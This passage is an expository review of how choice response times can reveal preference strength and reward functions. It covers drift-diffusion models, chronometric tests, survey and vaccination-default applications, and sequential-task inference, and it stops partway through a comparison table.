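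The usual method gives everyone the same noise. In *One Standard for All*, Berkovich and Meiran (2024) compare this to concluding that two American cities 200 miles apart are as far from each other as two French cities 200 kilometres apart. They simulated two groups of 50 people in a related model of evidence accumulation. The groups differed on average only in noise, but the usual method produced differences that did not exist. Their alternative fixes only the population's average noise and lets individuals vary around it. This avoids the false differences in their simulation, but it relies on assumptions about how people vary, because one person's choices and response times are not enough to determine her noise.

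Any comparison between people needs some assumption of this kind. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average preference of many annotators and assumes that they all have the same boundary and the same noise. An observer could instead measure everyone against choices between sums of money, but would then have to assume that a dollar is worth the same to each person.

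### Why close choices take longest

An annotator may spend the most time on the choices that matter least, where she is almost indifferent between two answers and loses hardly anything by picking the wrong one. Strzalecki argues that she would toss a coin if she knew she was indifferent, but she has to weigh the answers to find that out.

In *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) work out how long a sensible person should deliberate. In their model, she doesn't know the utilities of the two options, receives noisy signals about them, and loses a fixed amount of utility for each second she waits. She should stop when the expected benefit of thinking longer no longer outweighs that loss. The right stopping rule depends on what she knows at the start.

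Suppose she knows how large the difference is, but not which option is better. This is roughly the position of a person who has to tell whether a blurred letter is a "c" or an "e". With a difference of 2 and noise of 1, her log-odds that A is better are 4 times the total evidence, however long it took to collect. A total of 1 always makes her 98.2% sure. If the total is still near zero after a long time, she concludes that the signals happened to be noisy, and her beliefs are about the same as when she started. The best rule is then to wait until she reaches a fixed level of confidence, which is the constant boundary of the standard model.

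This is an awkward justification for using the model to measure preference strength, because a person choosing between two lunches doesn't usually know in advance how much better one is. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore consider someone who is also uncertain about the size of the difference. If the total is near zero after a long time, she concludes the lunches are about equally good, so she should stop and pick one.

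For example, suppose that before she starts, her uncertainty about the difference is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After $t$ seconds, her best estimate of the difference is the total evidence divided by $1+t$. If the total is 1, her estimate is 0.67 after half a second but only 0.17 after five seconds. The longer she has waited, the less she can expect to gain from waiting longer. The boundary she should use eventually shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to $1/t$.

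Her expectations also affect her speed. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to deliberate longer over two houses than over two lunches even if the utility difference is the same, because houses vary more and a mistake could be worse. An observer who assumed the same boundary for both would wrongly conclude that the preference between the houses was weaker.

### If the boundary shrinks

When the boundary shrinks over time, slow choices are less reliable than quick ones. Someone who decides at time $t$, when the boundary is $b(t)$, picks the better option with odds of $\exp(2\,\Delta u\,b(t))$ to 1. If $\Delta u = 1$ and the boundary falls from 2 to 0.5, accuracy falls from 98% for the quickest choices to 73% for the slowest.

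Fudenberg and colleagues looked for this in data from 39 people who had gone without food for three hours. Participants rated 70 foods from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices between pairs of foods. When the researchers assumed that the difference in ratings was the difference in utility, the best-fitting boundary shrank significantly for 36 participants. The raw times are less clear-cut, since only 12 participants showed a significant difference between mean times for correct and incorrect choices. All 12 were faster when they were correct.

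Slow choices can also be less accurate for other reasons. When researchers pool many pairs, the slow choices tend to be the close ones, so accuracy falls with time even if the boundary is constant. In Ratcliff's version of the model, slow errors arise because the drift varies from one occasion to the next. Krajbich says researchers still debate whether boundaries shrink. Recordings from monkeys' brains show activity rising to a constant level just before a decision.

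Strzalecki notes that closer choices still take longer on average when the boundary shrinks. But the identity no longer holds, because the average evidence at the moment of decision is no longer a fixed number times the mean choice. People settle strong preferences early, when the boundary is high, and weak ones later, when it is lower. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time therefore understates how much stronger the strong preferences are. If someone typically decides at a boundary of 1 when the options differ in value by 4, and at a boundary of one half when they differ by 1, the ratios are 4 and 2, so a preference four times as strong looks only twice as strong.

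With enough data, an observer can correct for this without knowing the shape of the boundary in advance. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, use the chance $p(t)$ that the person picks A when she decides at time $t$. The log-odds of this chance equal $2\,\Delta u\,b(t)$, so they trace the shape of the boundary. Putting this into the earlier argument about average evidence gives

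$$\Delta u^2 = \frac{1}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[(2p(t)-1)\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right].$$

Here $\Delta u$ is again in units of the person's noise. The formula works for any shape of boundary, as long as the person isn't exactly indifferent. For the annotator with a constant boundary of 1 and a difference of 2, the log-odds are always 4 and the mean time is 0.482. The right-hand side is then $0.964 \times 4 / 0.964 = 4$, which gives the correct difference of 2.

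Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues also show why averages cannot test the model. For a single pair of options, a constant boundary can match any mean choice and mean time, even if the person's accuracy changes over time in a way that such a boundary cannot produce. An observer with only these two averages can therefore always calculate a utility difference, whether or not the model is true. A test has to compare the whole distribution of times with the predicted one, or check that the utility differences between several options add up.

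Assuming that people deliberate optimally would not help, because Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki prove that any boundary is optimal for some pattern of change in the penalty for waiting. The correction needs many decisions about the same pair to estimate how accuracy changes from moment to moment. A laboratory can collect these repeated decisions, but an annotator who compares each pair of answers once does not provide them.

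## What does choice speed reveal when the decision process is unknown?

An observer who doubts the drift-diffusion model can still learn from response times, as long as people choose faster when their preference is stronger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows how much an observer can infer under this assumption.

In their model, the utility difference between two options varies from one occasion to the next. An annotator comparing answers A and B may notice a mistake in A today and overlook it tomorrow. Each time, she picks the answer that seems better. Her underlying utility difference $\Delta u$ is the average of these momentary differences, and she prefers A if $\Delta u$ is positive.

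### Why the more frequent choice may not be the preferred one

Suppose an annotator compares A and B 100 times. A seems better by 1 on 60 occasions, and B seems better by 3 on the other 40. She picks A 60% of the time, but A's average advantage is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so she prefers B. If B seemed better by only 1 on those 40 occasions, she would make the same choices, but A's average advantage would be 0.2 and she would prefer A.

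Choices show only how often the momentary difference is positive. If someone sometimes picks each option, and the observer assumes nothing about the noise, choice frequencies cannot show which option she prefers. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by assuming symmetric noise, which guarantees that the option she chooses more often is the one she prefers.

Noise can easily be skewed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between a sure dollar and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of winning 20 dollars. She values $m$ dollars at $m^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ varies with her mood and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the ticket only when $\alpha$ is above 1, which happens 40% of the time. But the ticket is sometimes better by as much as 2.31, while the dollar is never better by more than 0.83, so on average she values the ticket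 more, by 0.05.

This result depends on how we compare utilities across moods. The formula gives one dollar a utility of 1 in every mood. If 20 dollars had a utility of 1 in every mood instead, she would make the same choices, but the sure dollar would be better by about 0.05. The model fixes the comparison by assuming that, whatever her mood, she takes equally long to decide when the utility difference is equally large.

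### Which option leads at every moment

If B wins rarely but by a lot, the annotator should be quick when she picks B. In the model, the chronometric function $\tau$ applies to each momentary difference, and the observer does not need to know its shape. Let $p$ be the probability that she picks A, and let $F_A(t)$ be the share of her A choices that take at most $t$ seconds, with $F_B(t)$ the same for B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that she prefers A, whatever the noise looks like, if

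$$F_B(t) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad\text{for every } t.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-p$ shows that the inequality means that, at every point in time, she has picked A at least as often as B. The table shows how often each of two annotators has picked each answer within a given time, out of 100 decisions per annotator.

| Time limit | First annotator: A | First annotator: B | Second annotator: A | Second annotator: B |
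|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 10 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 seconds | 30 | 24 | 20 | 32 |
| 8 seconds | 50 | 38 | 45 | 38 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Both annotators pick A 60 times. The first is a little faster when she picks B, making 60% of her B choices within 4 seconds but only 50% of her A choices. A still has the higher running total at every time in the table, and if it also leads at all the times in between, she prefers A. For the second annotator, B leads early and A leads later, so the test reveals no preference in either direction. Her quick B choices reflect stronger momentary preferences than her slow A choices, but the observer can't tell whether that outweighs the greater number of A choices.

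To see why the test works, write $v$ for the momentary difference. The annotator picks A within $t$ seconds exactly when $v$ is at least as large as the difference that takes $t$ seconds. If A leads at every time, then for every size $s$, she favours A by more than $s$ at least as often as she favours B by more than $s$. The average difference is

$$\Delta u = \int_0^\infty \big[P(v > s) - P(v < -s)\big]\,ds.$$

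The expression in brackets is never negative, so neither is $\Delta u$.

A constant non-decision time affects the ratio of mean choice to mean decision time but not this test, because adding the same amount to every response time doesn't change the order of the response times for A and B choices.

With enough data, an observer who believes in a standard model loses nothing by using this more cautious test. If the noise is symmetric, the preferred option always passes, even if response times contain additional random variation independent of the utilities. It also passes under the drift-diffusion model, whether the boundary is constant or shrinks.

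Real data often fail the test. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) report that slightly more than 60% of the choices in an earlier experiment with snacks revealed a preference in this way. The others could reflect skewed noise or too few repetitions. When there are few repetitions, one or two quick choices of the less preferred snack can make it the more common choice among the fastest responses.

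The test can also show whether inconsistent choices are mistakes. Someone who usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A might have consistent preferences but skewed noise in their choices. According to Benkert and colleagues, later work found that a sizable fraction of such choices reveal preferences that are actually cyclic, which no utility function can represent.

### A measure of preference strength

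If the noise is symmetric, choice frequencies already show which option a person prefers, and response times can show how the strengths of different preferences compare. The momentary difference is above its average on half of all occasions. If the annotator prefers A, she picks A on all of those occasions, and they are also her fastest A choices. So the time $\theta$ by which she has picked A in half of all trials is the time that a difference of exactly $\Delta u$ takes:

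$$F_A(\theta) = \frac{1}{2p}, \qquad \theta = \tau(\Delta u).$$

If she picks A in 80 out of 100 trials, $\theta$ is the time of her 50th-fastest A choice. A smaller $\theta$ means a stronger preference, provided that the chronometric function is the same for every pair. (The 2018 working paper used the $(1-p)/p$ percentile instead, which gives the time that a difference of $2\Delta u$ takes. In theory both percentiles rank pairs in the same order.)

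With this measure, an observer can rank two answers that the annotator never compared directly. Suppose she picks A over C in 80 of 100 trials, with $\theta = 3$ seconds, and B over C in 90 of 100 trials, with $\theta = 5$ seconds. The smaller $\theta$ for A means that A is further above C than B is, so she prefers A to B. She may pick B more consistently only because her judgement of that pair is less noisy, so the frequencies alone might suggest the wrong order. Comparing mean or median times instead of $\theta$ could also give the wrong order, because the right percentile depends on how often she picks the preferred answer.

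A stronger assumption allows the observer to predict how often she would pick A over B. The noise must have the same distribution for every pair, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, though the observer need not know its shape. Suppose she picks A over C in 90 out of 100 trials and B over C in 80 out of 100, with $\theta = 5$ seconds for B and C. If she has picked A over C in 67 of the 100 trials within 5 seconds, the prediction is that she will pick A over B 67% of the time. In those 67 trials, A beat C by more than B beats C on average, and the same noise would make A beat B. In general, if she picks both A and B over C more than half the time, and A at least as often as B,

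$$P(A \text{ over } B) = p_{AC}\,F_{AC}(\theta_{BC}),$$

where the subscripts show which pair each quantity comes from. An observer who was sure of the Bradley–Terry model could have predicted 69% from the frequencies of 90% and 80% alone. The response times replace the assumption about the shape of the noise.

### How well the predictions work

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested the strength measure on the snack data and correctly predicted 80.7% of choices in pairs they had not used to make the predictions. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) applied it to two existing lottery experiments. In one, 60 people faced each of 20 pairs 48 times under varying conditions. In the other, 30 people faced each of 10 pairs 20 times. The researchers ranked the lotteries using only comparisons with one reference lottery, then predicted the remaining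 choices.

The new method, which uses response times, got 76% right in the first experiment and 72% in the second. Standard methods, which estimate a person's attitude to risk from a formula for utility, got at most 60% and 59%. This is a large improvement, but it may not all come from response times, because the new method also drops the utility formula, which all the methods it was compared with used. A comparison with a ranking based on choice frequencies alone, without a formula, would have been more informative.

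The method no longer clearly outperformed the standard methods when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used it to predict exact choice frequencies, which requires the stronger assumption about noise. Its average error was 21 percentage points in the first experiment and 26 in the second, compared with 14 and 19 for the best standard method in each, but no standard method beat it in both. On the snack data, its error was 24 percentage points, compared with 21 for an earlier prediction based on the drift-diffusion model.

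### How much the observer must know about speed

Benkert and colleagues, in a version revised in October 2026, explain in general what choices and response times can reveal. They consider any quantity that leads to one answer when it is positive and to another when it is negative. It could be the momentary utility difference of one person, or happiness across a population that answers a yes-or-no question. Let $G(v)$ be the probability that this quantity is at most $v$. Let $\tau_A^{-1}(t)$ be the strength of preference at which someone takes $t$ seconds to pick A, with $\tau_B^{-1}(t)$ the same for B. Then

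$$P(\text{A within } t) = 1 - G\big(\tau_A^{-1}(t)\big), \qquad P(\text{B within } t) = G\big(-\tau_B^{-1}(t)\big).$$

The data determine the left-hand sides, but $G$ and the chronometric function always appear together on the right. If an annotator makes half of her A choices within 3 seconds, the median preference strength behind those choices is whatever strength produces a 3-second response, which could be 1 or 10 depending on the chronometric function.

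The observer can still draw any conclusion that doesn't depend on the unknown function. Benkert and colleagues suggest converting response times into strengths with any convenient function, such as 1 divided by the time. The true distribution of strengths is a stretched version of the result. If a property holds in the converted data and remains true under every stretch that the observer considers possible, it also holds in the true distribution. The table shows what this means for several assumptions.

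| What the observer assumes about the chronometric function | What the data can reveal |
|---|---|
| Stronger preferences give faster choices | How often people pick each option, and the order of strength among one person's choices of the same option |
| It is also the same for both options | Which option is better on average |
| It is the same for two groups, but may differ between options | Whether one group is higher throughout the distribution |
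| It is the same for both options and both groups | Which group has the higher average, if the difference in their distributions is clear enough |
| The observer knows it up to a constant factor | How large averages and inequalities are relative to one another |
| The observer knows it exactly | The entire distribution |

The test in the second row checks which option leads at every moment. It fails if, for example, the button for B is harder to reach, so that B choices take longer than A choices at the same preference strength. An observer who suspects a delay of 20% can compare the number of A choices within $t$ seconds with the number of B choices within $1.2t$ seconds. If A leads for every delay she considers plausible, the conclusion holds.

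People also differ in how fast they respond to any question. Benkert and colleagues correct for this by dividing each person's response time by her time on a simple baseline question, such as one about marital status. This correction does not help if one group finds the main question more confusing than another group does but answers the baseline question just as quickly.

### Applications to surveys and experiments

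Benkert and colleagues first tried to work out what people would choose without a nudge. In an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech, about 600 people said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccination. One group had an appointment by default and could opt out, another had no appointment and could opt in, and a third had no default.

The method assumes that both defaults shift people's judgement by the same amount in opposite directions. A person who is truly indifferent should then decline under opt-in as quickly as she accepts under opt-out. Benkert and colleagues find the time when the share who have declined under opt-in equals the share who have not yet accepted under opt-out. They use that share to estimate how many people would decline without a default.

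| | Share declining vaccination |
|---|---|
| Opt-in | 34.2% |
| Opt-out | 30.3% |
| No default | 33.5% |
| Prediction from response times | 33.8% |
| Prediction from averaging the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Prediction from people who resist the default | 31.5% |

The last prediction assumes that everyone who chooses against a default is following a true preference, and that people who follow defaults have the same preferences as those who don't.

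Response times gave the closest prediction, but the defaults made a difference of only 3.9 percentage points. With about 200 people in each group, each share has a standard error of about 3 points, so some of the accuracy is probably due to chance. Benkert and colleagues redrew the two default groups at random 5,000 times, and response times gave the closest prediction in 56.7% of the samples. In 2,743 samples, the share without a default lay between the shares in the two default groups, which made it clear which default suited more of the people it influenced. Response times identified the better default in 65.8% of these samples, and the method based on people who resist the default did so in 33.8%.

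The second application tests whether extra income adds less happiness for people who already earn more. In a survey, 3,743 people said whether they were "rather happy" or "rather unhappy". The share of happy people rose less from middle to high incomes than from low to middle incomes, but average happiness may not have followed the same pattern, because a few rich people might be extremely happy. Such people should answer "happy" very quickly. Benkert and colleagues therefore compared the middle group with a mixture of the low and high groups. They found the data consistent with a condition that guarantees diminishing gains, and clearly rejected the reverse condition. This rejection does not rule out increasing gains, because the reverse condition is sufficient for them but not necessary.

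Response times can also help to predict who will change their minds. Someone who takes a long time to say no is probably close to saying yes. Benkert and colleagues used data from 1,200 people who judged whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. Pushing a man in front of a trolley was approved by 43.3%, and pulling a lever to divert the trolley towards one person by 83.6%. From the answers and response times in the pushing case alone, the researchers predicted which of two groups, such as women or men, would shift more in the lever case. They could make predictions for eight of nine pairs of groups, and all eight were right.

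It is unclear how much the response times contributed. The method can normally predict a larger shift in one group only if more people in that group say no at the start. That group also has more people left to persuade, so the initial answers alone might have predicted much of the pattern.

### From order towards a scale

In *Response Time and Utility*, Echenique and Saito (2017) study a simpler case, in which a person always makes the same choice between two given options and takes the same time to make it. If she takes 3 seconds to choose A over B and 3 seconds to choose B over C, the two utility differences are equal, so the difference between A and C is twice as large. If she chooses A over C in 2 seconds, then 2 seconds corresponds to twice the utility difference that 3 seconds does. With options at every level of utility, an observer can work out the whole chronometric function this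 way, up to a constant factor. The utilities are then identifiable up to scale and an additive constant, which is as much as choices between gambles reveal.

The person's choices can also show whether she decides faster when the difference between the options is larger. Someone who knew the size of the difference but not which option was better might decide faster when it was small, because little was at stake. Echenique and Saito's theory covers both patterns. If she prefers A to B and B to C, her choice between A and C should be the fastest of the three if larger differences speed her up, and the slowest if they slow her down.

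With only a few options, the observer gets a partial ranking of differences instead of a scale. Suppose the commuter from the late-evening example takes 4 seconds to choose riding home over walking at once, and 3 seconds to choose walking at once over waiting in vain and then walking. The slower choice indicates the smaller difference, so walking at once is closer in utility to the ride than to the wasted wait. If the ride has a utility of 1 and the wasted wait 0, walking at once has a utility above 0.5. She should therefore walk if the chance of a bus is 50% or less, which the observer could not have learned from her ranking of the three outcomes alone. But if the chance is 80%, the observer cannot tell what she should do, because the utility of walking at once could be 0.6 or 0.9.

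Echenique and Saito acknowledge that real choices and response times are noisy. If the noise is symmetric, $\theta$ can replace the fixed response time, because $\theta$ also depends only on the underlying difference. An observer could then, in principle, build the same scale from noisy data, but would need many repetitions of each choice and a very large range of options. In a realistic experiment, without a model of the decision process, response times can reveal the order of the options and the order of some of the differences between them, but not the exact sizes of those differences.

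## Would decision times remove the ambiguity in sequential tasks?

If the commuter waits at the bus stop, she may face the same choice again five minutes later, so she compares the long-run values of waiting (−1.82) and walking (−3). Suppose she makes each decision by drift diffusion, with a drift equal to the difference between these values. Her decision times would then reveal the size of that difference, but not how much of it comes from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

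### What the times settle

The table shows four Boltzmann-rational commuters under the old timetable. Times are in seconds. The noise strength is 1, so a boundary of 0.5 gives a temperature of 1.

| Reward for waiting | Reward for walking | Boundary $a$ | Difference in long-run value | Waits | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 77% | 0.22 |
| 0 | −1.18 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 77% | 0.22 |
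| 0.65 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 77% | 0.22 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.59 | 77% | 0.90 |

All four commuters make the same choices. The last one cares half as much about everything and is twice as careful, so her slower decisions distinguish her from the others. The first three differ only by potential shaping. They have the same drift and the same boundary, so their decision times have the same distribution and can't be used to tell them apart.

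The same is true of any task with two actions in each state. Let $D(s)$ be the amount by which the better action, A, beats the other, B, in state $s$. Choices and times together reveal $D(s)$ in units of the person's noise. Now pick any number $v(s)$ for each state and set

$$R(s,A) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,A)\,v(s'),$$

$$R(s,B) = v(s) - D(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,B)\,v(s').$$

Under these rewards, A is worth $v(s)$ and B is worth $v(s) - D(s)$. The difference is $D(s)$ whatever $v$ is, so every $v$ predicts the same choices at the same speed. For an entropy-regularised agent, the rewards that fit are the ones Cao and colleagues listed. Their theorem assumes the temperature is known. Decision times would supply the temperature but still leave one free number per state.

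The argument applies to drift diffusion and to any other model in which decision speed depends only on how far apart the actions are in long-run value. Each step follows from established formulas, but no published work seems to state the result, test it or contradict it.

### Times and a second environment

Decision times are more useful if the environment also changes. The methods that compare two environments assume that the person's temperature is the same in both, and decision times make this assumption unnecessary.

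Suppose the bus company cuts the chance of a bus in any five minutes from 50% to 40%, and the first commuter responds by thinking more carefully, so her boundary rises from 0.5 to 1. Waiting is now worth −2.17, only 0.83 better than walking, but she waits 84% of the time instead of 77% because she makes fewer mistakes. An observer who sees only her choices and assumes a temperature of 1 throughout has to explain the increase in waiting through her rewards. The only rewards that fit are 1.32 for waiting and 1.22 for walking, which would wrongly suggest that she enjoys both.

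An observer who also times her decisions sees the mean time rise from 0.22 to 0.82 seconds. The drift-diffusion formulas then give the correct boundary and the correct difference under each timetable, and the two differences together give the true rewards of −1 and −3. The observer must again know that being at home has a reward of 0 and that her noise has not changed.

### Models that combine learning with drift diffusion

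Psychologists already fit reinforcement-learning drift-diffusion models, in which the drift depends on learned values. In these models, a person keeps an estimate of each option's reward and updates it after every outcome. The drift on each trial is proportional to the difference between the current estimates. The experimenter sets the rewards, so the unknowns are how fast people learn, how cautious they are and how strongly the estimates affect their choices.

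In *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments*, Bian, Guo and Wang (2025) applied such a model to 153 people with depression and 31 without. On each of 100 trials, participants judged whether a cartoon face's mouth was short or long. Correct answers earned rewards more often for one mouth length than for the other. The model also allowed for lapses, in which people stop paying attention and guess.

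In simulations, a version without response times correctly identified lapses on about 80% of trials, and the full model did better. Leaving out lapses roughly halved the estimated effect of value on drift. In the real data, participants with depression took longer to decide when they were engaged. Bian and colleagues deliberately ignored the later consequences of a choice, so their results cannot show whether response times help to separate immediate from future rewards.

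The closest test with more than one step comes from Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*. They analysed data from 554 people aged 14 to 24. Participants first chose between two pictures, each of which usually led to its own second pair of pictures but sometimes to the other's. They then chose from that pair and either won a play pound or got nothing. Someone who plans ahead works out which first choice is likely to lead to the best second pair, while someone who doesn't plan repeats whatever worked before. The model estimates how much weight each person gives to these two strategies.

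Choice speed at the second stage was informative about planning at the first. In simulations, the pair containing the best picture also tended to have the larger difference in value between its two pictures, averaging 0.59 versus 0.27 for the other pair. Planners usually reach the better pair by the common route, so they should choose faster after a common transition than after a rare one.

With 200 simulated trials, the correlation between the true and estimated planning weights was 0.61 from choices alone and 0.90 from choices and times. Choices alone needed about 1,000 trials to reach 0.82. The benefit did not carry over to real participants, who were tested twice, about a year and a half apart on average. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the correlation between the two sessions' estimates was 0.16 without times and 0.20 with them. When they also used information about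 the group, it was 0.21 without times and 0.14 with them. People may have changed between sessions, but the simulation was also bound to make the model look better than real data would, because it assumed the model was true.

*The catecholamine precursor Tyrosine reduces autonomic arousal and decreases decision thresholds* also uses drift diffusion modelling at both stages of a sequential task to compare a food supplement with a placebo. Neither study tried to infer an unknown reward function.

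### If good options speed people up

Choices don't reveal potential shaping because it changes the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. If people decide faster when all their options are good, decision times should reveal it.

There is evidence that they do. Fontanesi, Gluth and colleagues (2019), in *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions*, had 27 people learn about four options that paid 36, 40, 50 and 54 points on average. Participants were equally accurate with the more valuable pairs and the less valuable ones, at 81%, but took 1.35 seconds over the former and 1.48 over the latter. In the best-fitting model, the boundary falls as the average value of the options rises:

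$$a = \exp\left(\alpha + \beta\,\bar Q\right), \qquad \beta < 0,$$

where $\bar Q$ is that average.

If the same rule held at the bus stop, the commuter would be more cautious when she dislikes waiting. With her true rewards, the two actions are worth −2.41 on average, but with rewards of 0 and −1.18 they are worth −0.59. An observer who knew $\beta$ could work out each state's average value from its boundary, up to a shared constant, and so recover the whole reward function up to a constant. An observer who didn't know $\beta$ would get a different reward function for each possible $\beta$, and would first need to measure $\beta$ in tasks with known rewards.

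The speed-up may have another cause. Miletić, Boag and colleagues (2021), in *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks*, analysed data from 55 people who made 208 choices each, and found that the standard combined model predicted response times that varied far too much. A race model, in which evidence for each option builds up separately and the first to reach its boundary wins, fitted better and also allows for more than two options. Evidence for an option built up faster when its value exceeded its rival's by more (average weight 2.25) and when the sum of the two values was higher (weight 0.36). Letting the drift-diffusion model's parameters vary from trial to trial removed most, but not all, of its disadvantage.

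In this account, evidence accumulates faster when the options are valuable, but the boundary stays the same. Miletić and colleagues object to a value-dependent boundary because it would require people to reset their caution as soon as they saw the options, which researchers usually consider impossible. An observer would infer different values from the same decision speed depending on which model they used.

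Both models are also a problem for the first half of the derivation. Fontanesi and colleagues found that the drift levels off when the difference in value is large, so an observer who assumed the drift was proportional to that difference would underestimate strong preferences. In both experiments, a choice affected only the points from that trial. It is unknown whether people speed up when the long-run value of their situation is high, or only when the next payoff is high.

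### Vigour

How fast people act, as opposed to how fast they decide, might reveal more. In 2007 Yael Niv and colleagues proposed that animals trade off effort against delay. If acting within $\tau$ seconds costs $C/\tau$ in effort, and each second of delay forfeits the average rate of reward $\rho$, then the total cost $C/\tau + \rho\tau$ is lowest at

$$\tau = \sqrt{C/\rho}.$$

A rat that earns food four times as fast should therefore press its lever twice as fast. An observer who knew $C$ could calculate $\rho$, which can't be inferred from choices alone because adding a constant to every reward leaves the choices unchanged.

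But $\rho$ is a single number for the whole environment, and shaping leaves one number undetermined for each state. For the two reward functions that fit the coin-flipping agent, adding 1 to every reward in the first and 0.95 to every reward in the second gives both an average of 0.31 per step, so both predict the same vigour. They still predict different behaviour when switching stops working in state 1.

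Reza Shadmehr and colleagues have argued that the speed of a movement reflects how much a person values its goal. Movement speed could therefore provide a number for each state. Suppose someone can walk to a concert briskly in two steps or slowly in three, with a discount factor of 0.9. Arriving is worth $0.81V$ to her now if she hurries and $0.729V$ if she doesn't. If the extra effort of hurrying reduces her reward by 0.081, she should hurry only if $V$ is above 1. Her pace is evidence about the value of arriving itself, not only about how it compares with going somewhere else.

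This works only if the observer knows how much the walker dislikes effort, and if nothing else about the walk matters to the walker. Someone may walk slowly because they are enjoying the evening, or quickly because it is raining.

Recording pauses as actions does not by itself remove the ambiguity. *NeuRL* (2022) describes a rat that has to hold down a lever until a cue and then release it within 0.6 seconds. Time advances in steps of 0.2 seconds, and at each step the rat either stays or releases. Its timing is then a series of choices, so Cao and colleagues' result still applies. Cutting time into steps creates more states, each with its own free number. An observer needs an assumption, such as Niv's, about how time and effort reduce reward.

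### Planning time

Decisions can also be slow because the long-run values are hard to work out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, represent this as a hidden budget that limits how long an agent's planning algorithm runs, and they infer the budget together with the agent's goals. On navigation routes, human utterances and human chess games, their models did at least as well as Boltzmann models, and the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill and task difficulty.

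Measuring thinking time would give an observer direct evidence about the budget, which could help separate mistakes from preferences. For example, a chess player who loses her queen after two seconds' thought probably overlooked something.

Planning time might even separate immediate from future rewards. Suppose people compare only immediate rewards when rushed, and long-run values when they have plenty of time. If the coin-flipping agent were rushed in state 1, it would still choose at random under the first reward function, but it would switch 71% of the time under the second. Rushed and unhurried choices would then work like choices under two discount factors, one of them zero, so they would determine the reward up to a constant if the condition that Rolland and colleagues gave for that case holds.

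All this depends on hurried people being short-sighted, but they might instead fall back on habit, like the participants in the two-stage task who repeat whatever worked before. Such habits already reflect later rewards, so hurried choices would not reveal the immediate rewards alone.

The observer has to subtract planning time as well as reading time from the response time. Otherwise a strong preference in a complicated situation would look like a weak one in a simple situation.

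### What nobody has tested

No experiment seems to have used decision times to infer an unknown reward function in a task with several steps. Work on reward learning with response times, such as *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), deals with one-off comparisons between two responses.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, combine a long task with timing. They analysed the routes, speech and pauses of 400 older adults who were asked to describe a route through a supermarket to collect ingredients. But they fixed the reward function in advance, because they wanted to detect cognitive decline. They also gave each person separate parameters for choosing actions and for speaking and pausing. In such a model, a long pause cannot change any conclusion about how much better one route is than another.

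A first test could turn the bus stop example into a computer game. One group of players would get −1 point for waiting and −3 for walking, and another would get 0 and −1.18. Both groups would have the same bus timetable and discounting. If only differences in long-run value affect speed, both groups should make the same choices and take equally long. If the second group is faster, decision times contain information about the level of value, and an observer could begin to work out how to use it.

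## Do people choose faster when they prefer more strongly, and what else changes their speed?

On average, people choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly. Researchers have found this pattern in choices between gambles, foods and delayed payments, in survey answers, and in decisions that take hours or months. But many other things affect how fast people choose, and a single response time is usually weak evidence of how strong someone's preference is.

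### Laboratory choices

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested how much an observer can learn from speed alone. In one task, people chose between $25 straight away and a larger sum later. If someone values $x$ dollars after $D$ days at $x/(1+kD)$, $k$ measures her impatience. Someone with $k = 0.02$ is indifferent between $25 now and $40 in 30 days. They estimated each person's $k$ from all her choices, and took her preference in a particular choice to be stronger the further her $k$ was from the value that would make her indifferent. They used similar measures for gambles and for dividing money with a stranger. In every dataset, people took longest when they were close to indifference.

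Speed was informative even after one question. In a gambling experiment, all 61 participants first decided whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Declining showed only that a person weighed losses at least 1.6 times as heavily as gains. Among the 44 who declined, quicker people tended to be more loss-averse, as estimated from 30 choices. The rank correlation was 0.43 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the quicker of two people who declined is more loss-averse about 65% of the time.

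Konovalov and Krajbich also tried to infer preferences from response times alone. This is possible if each person answers several questions. Suppose two people each take 5 seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. When the later sum rises to $50, one of them speeds up to 4 seconds and the other slows down to 6. The larger sum made the choice easier for the first person, who was probably already willing to wait, and harder for the second, who probably wanted the $25.

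They compared two ways of doing this. One fitted the drift-diffusion model to the response times. The other took the slowest tenth of each person's choices, calculated the preferences that would make the person indifferent in each, and averaged them. The table shows how closely the resulting estimates matched the preferences estimated from choices. The first column of numbers comes from a simpler exercise, which ranked people by their speed on a few questions that they had all answered the same way.

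| What the task measured | Speed among people who chose the same | Times alone, drift-diffusion model | Times alone, slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aversion to losses | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Impatience | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Dislike of having more than the other person | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Dislike of having less than the other person | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

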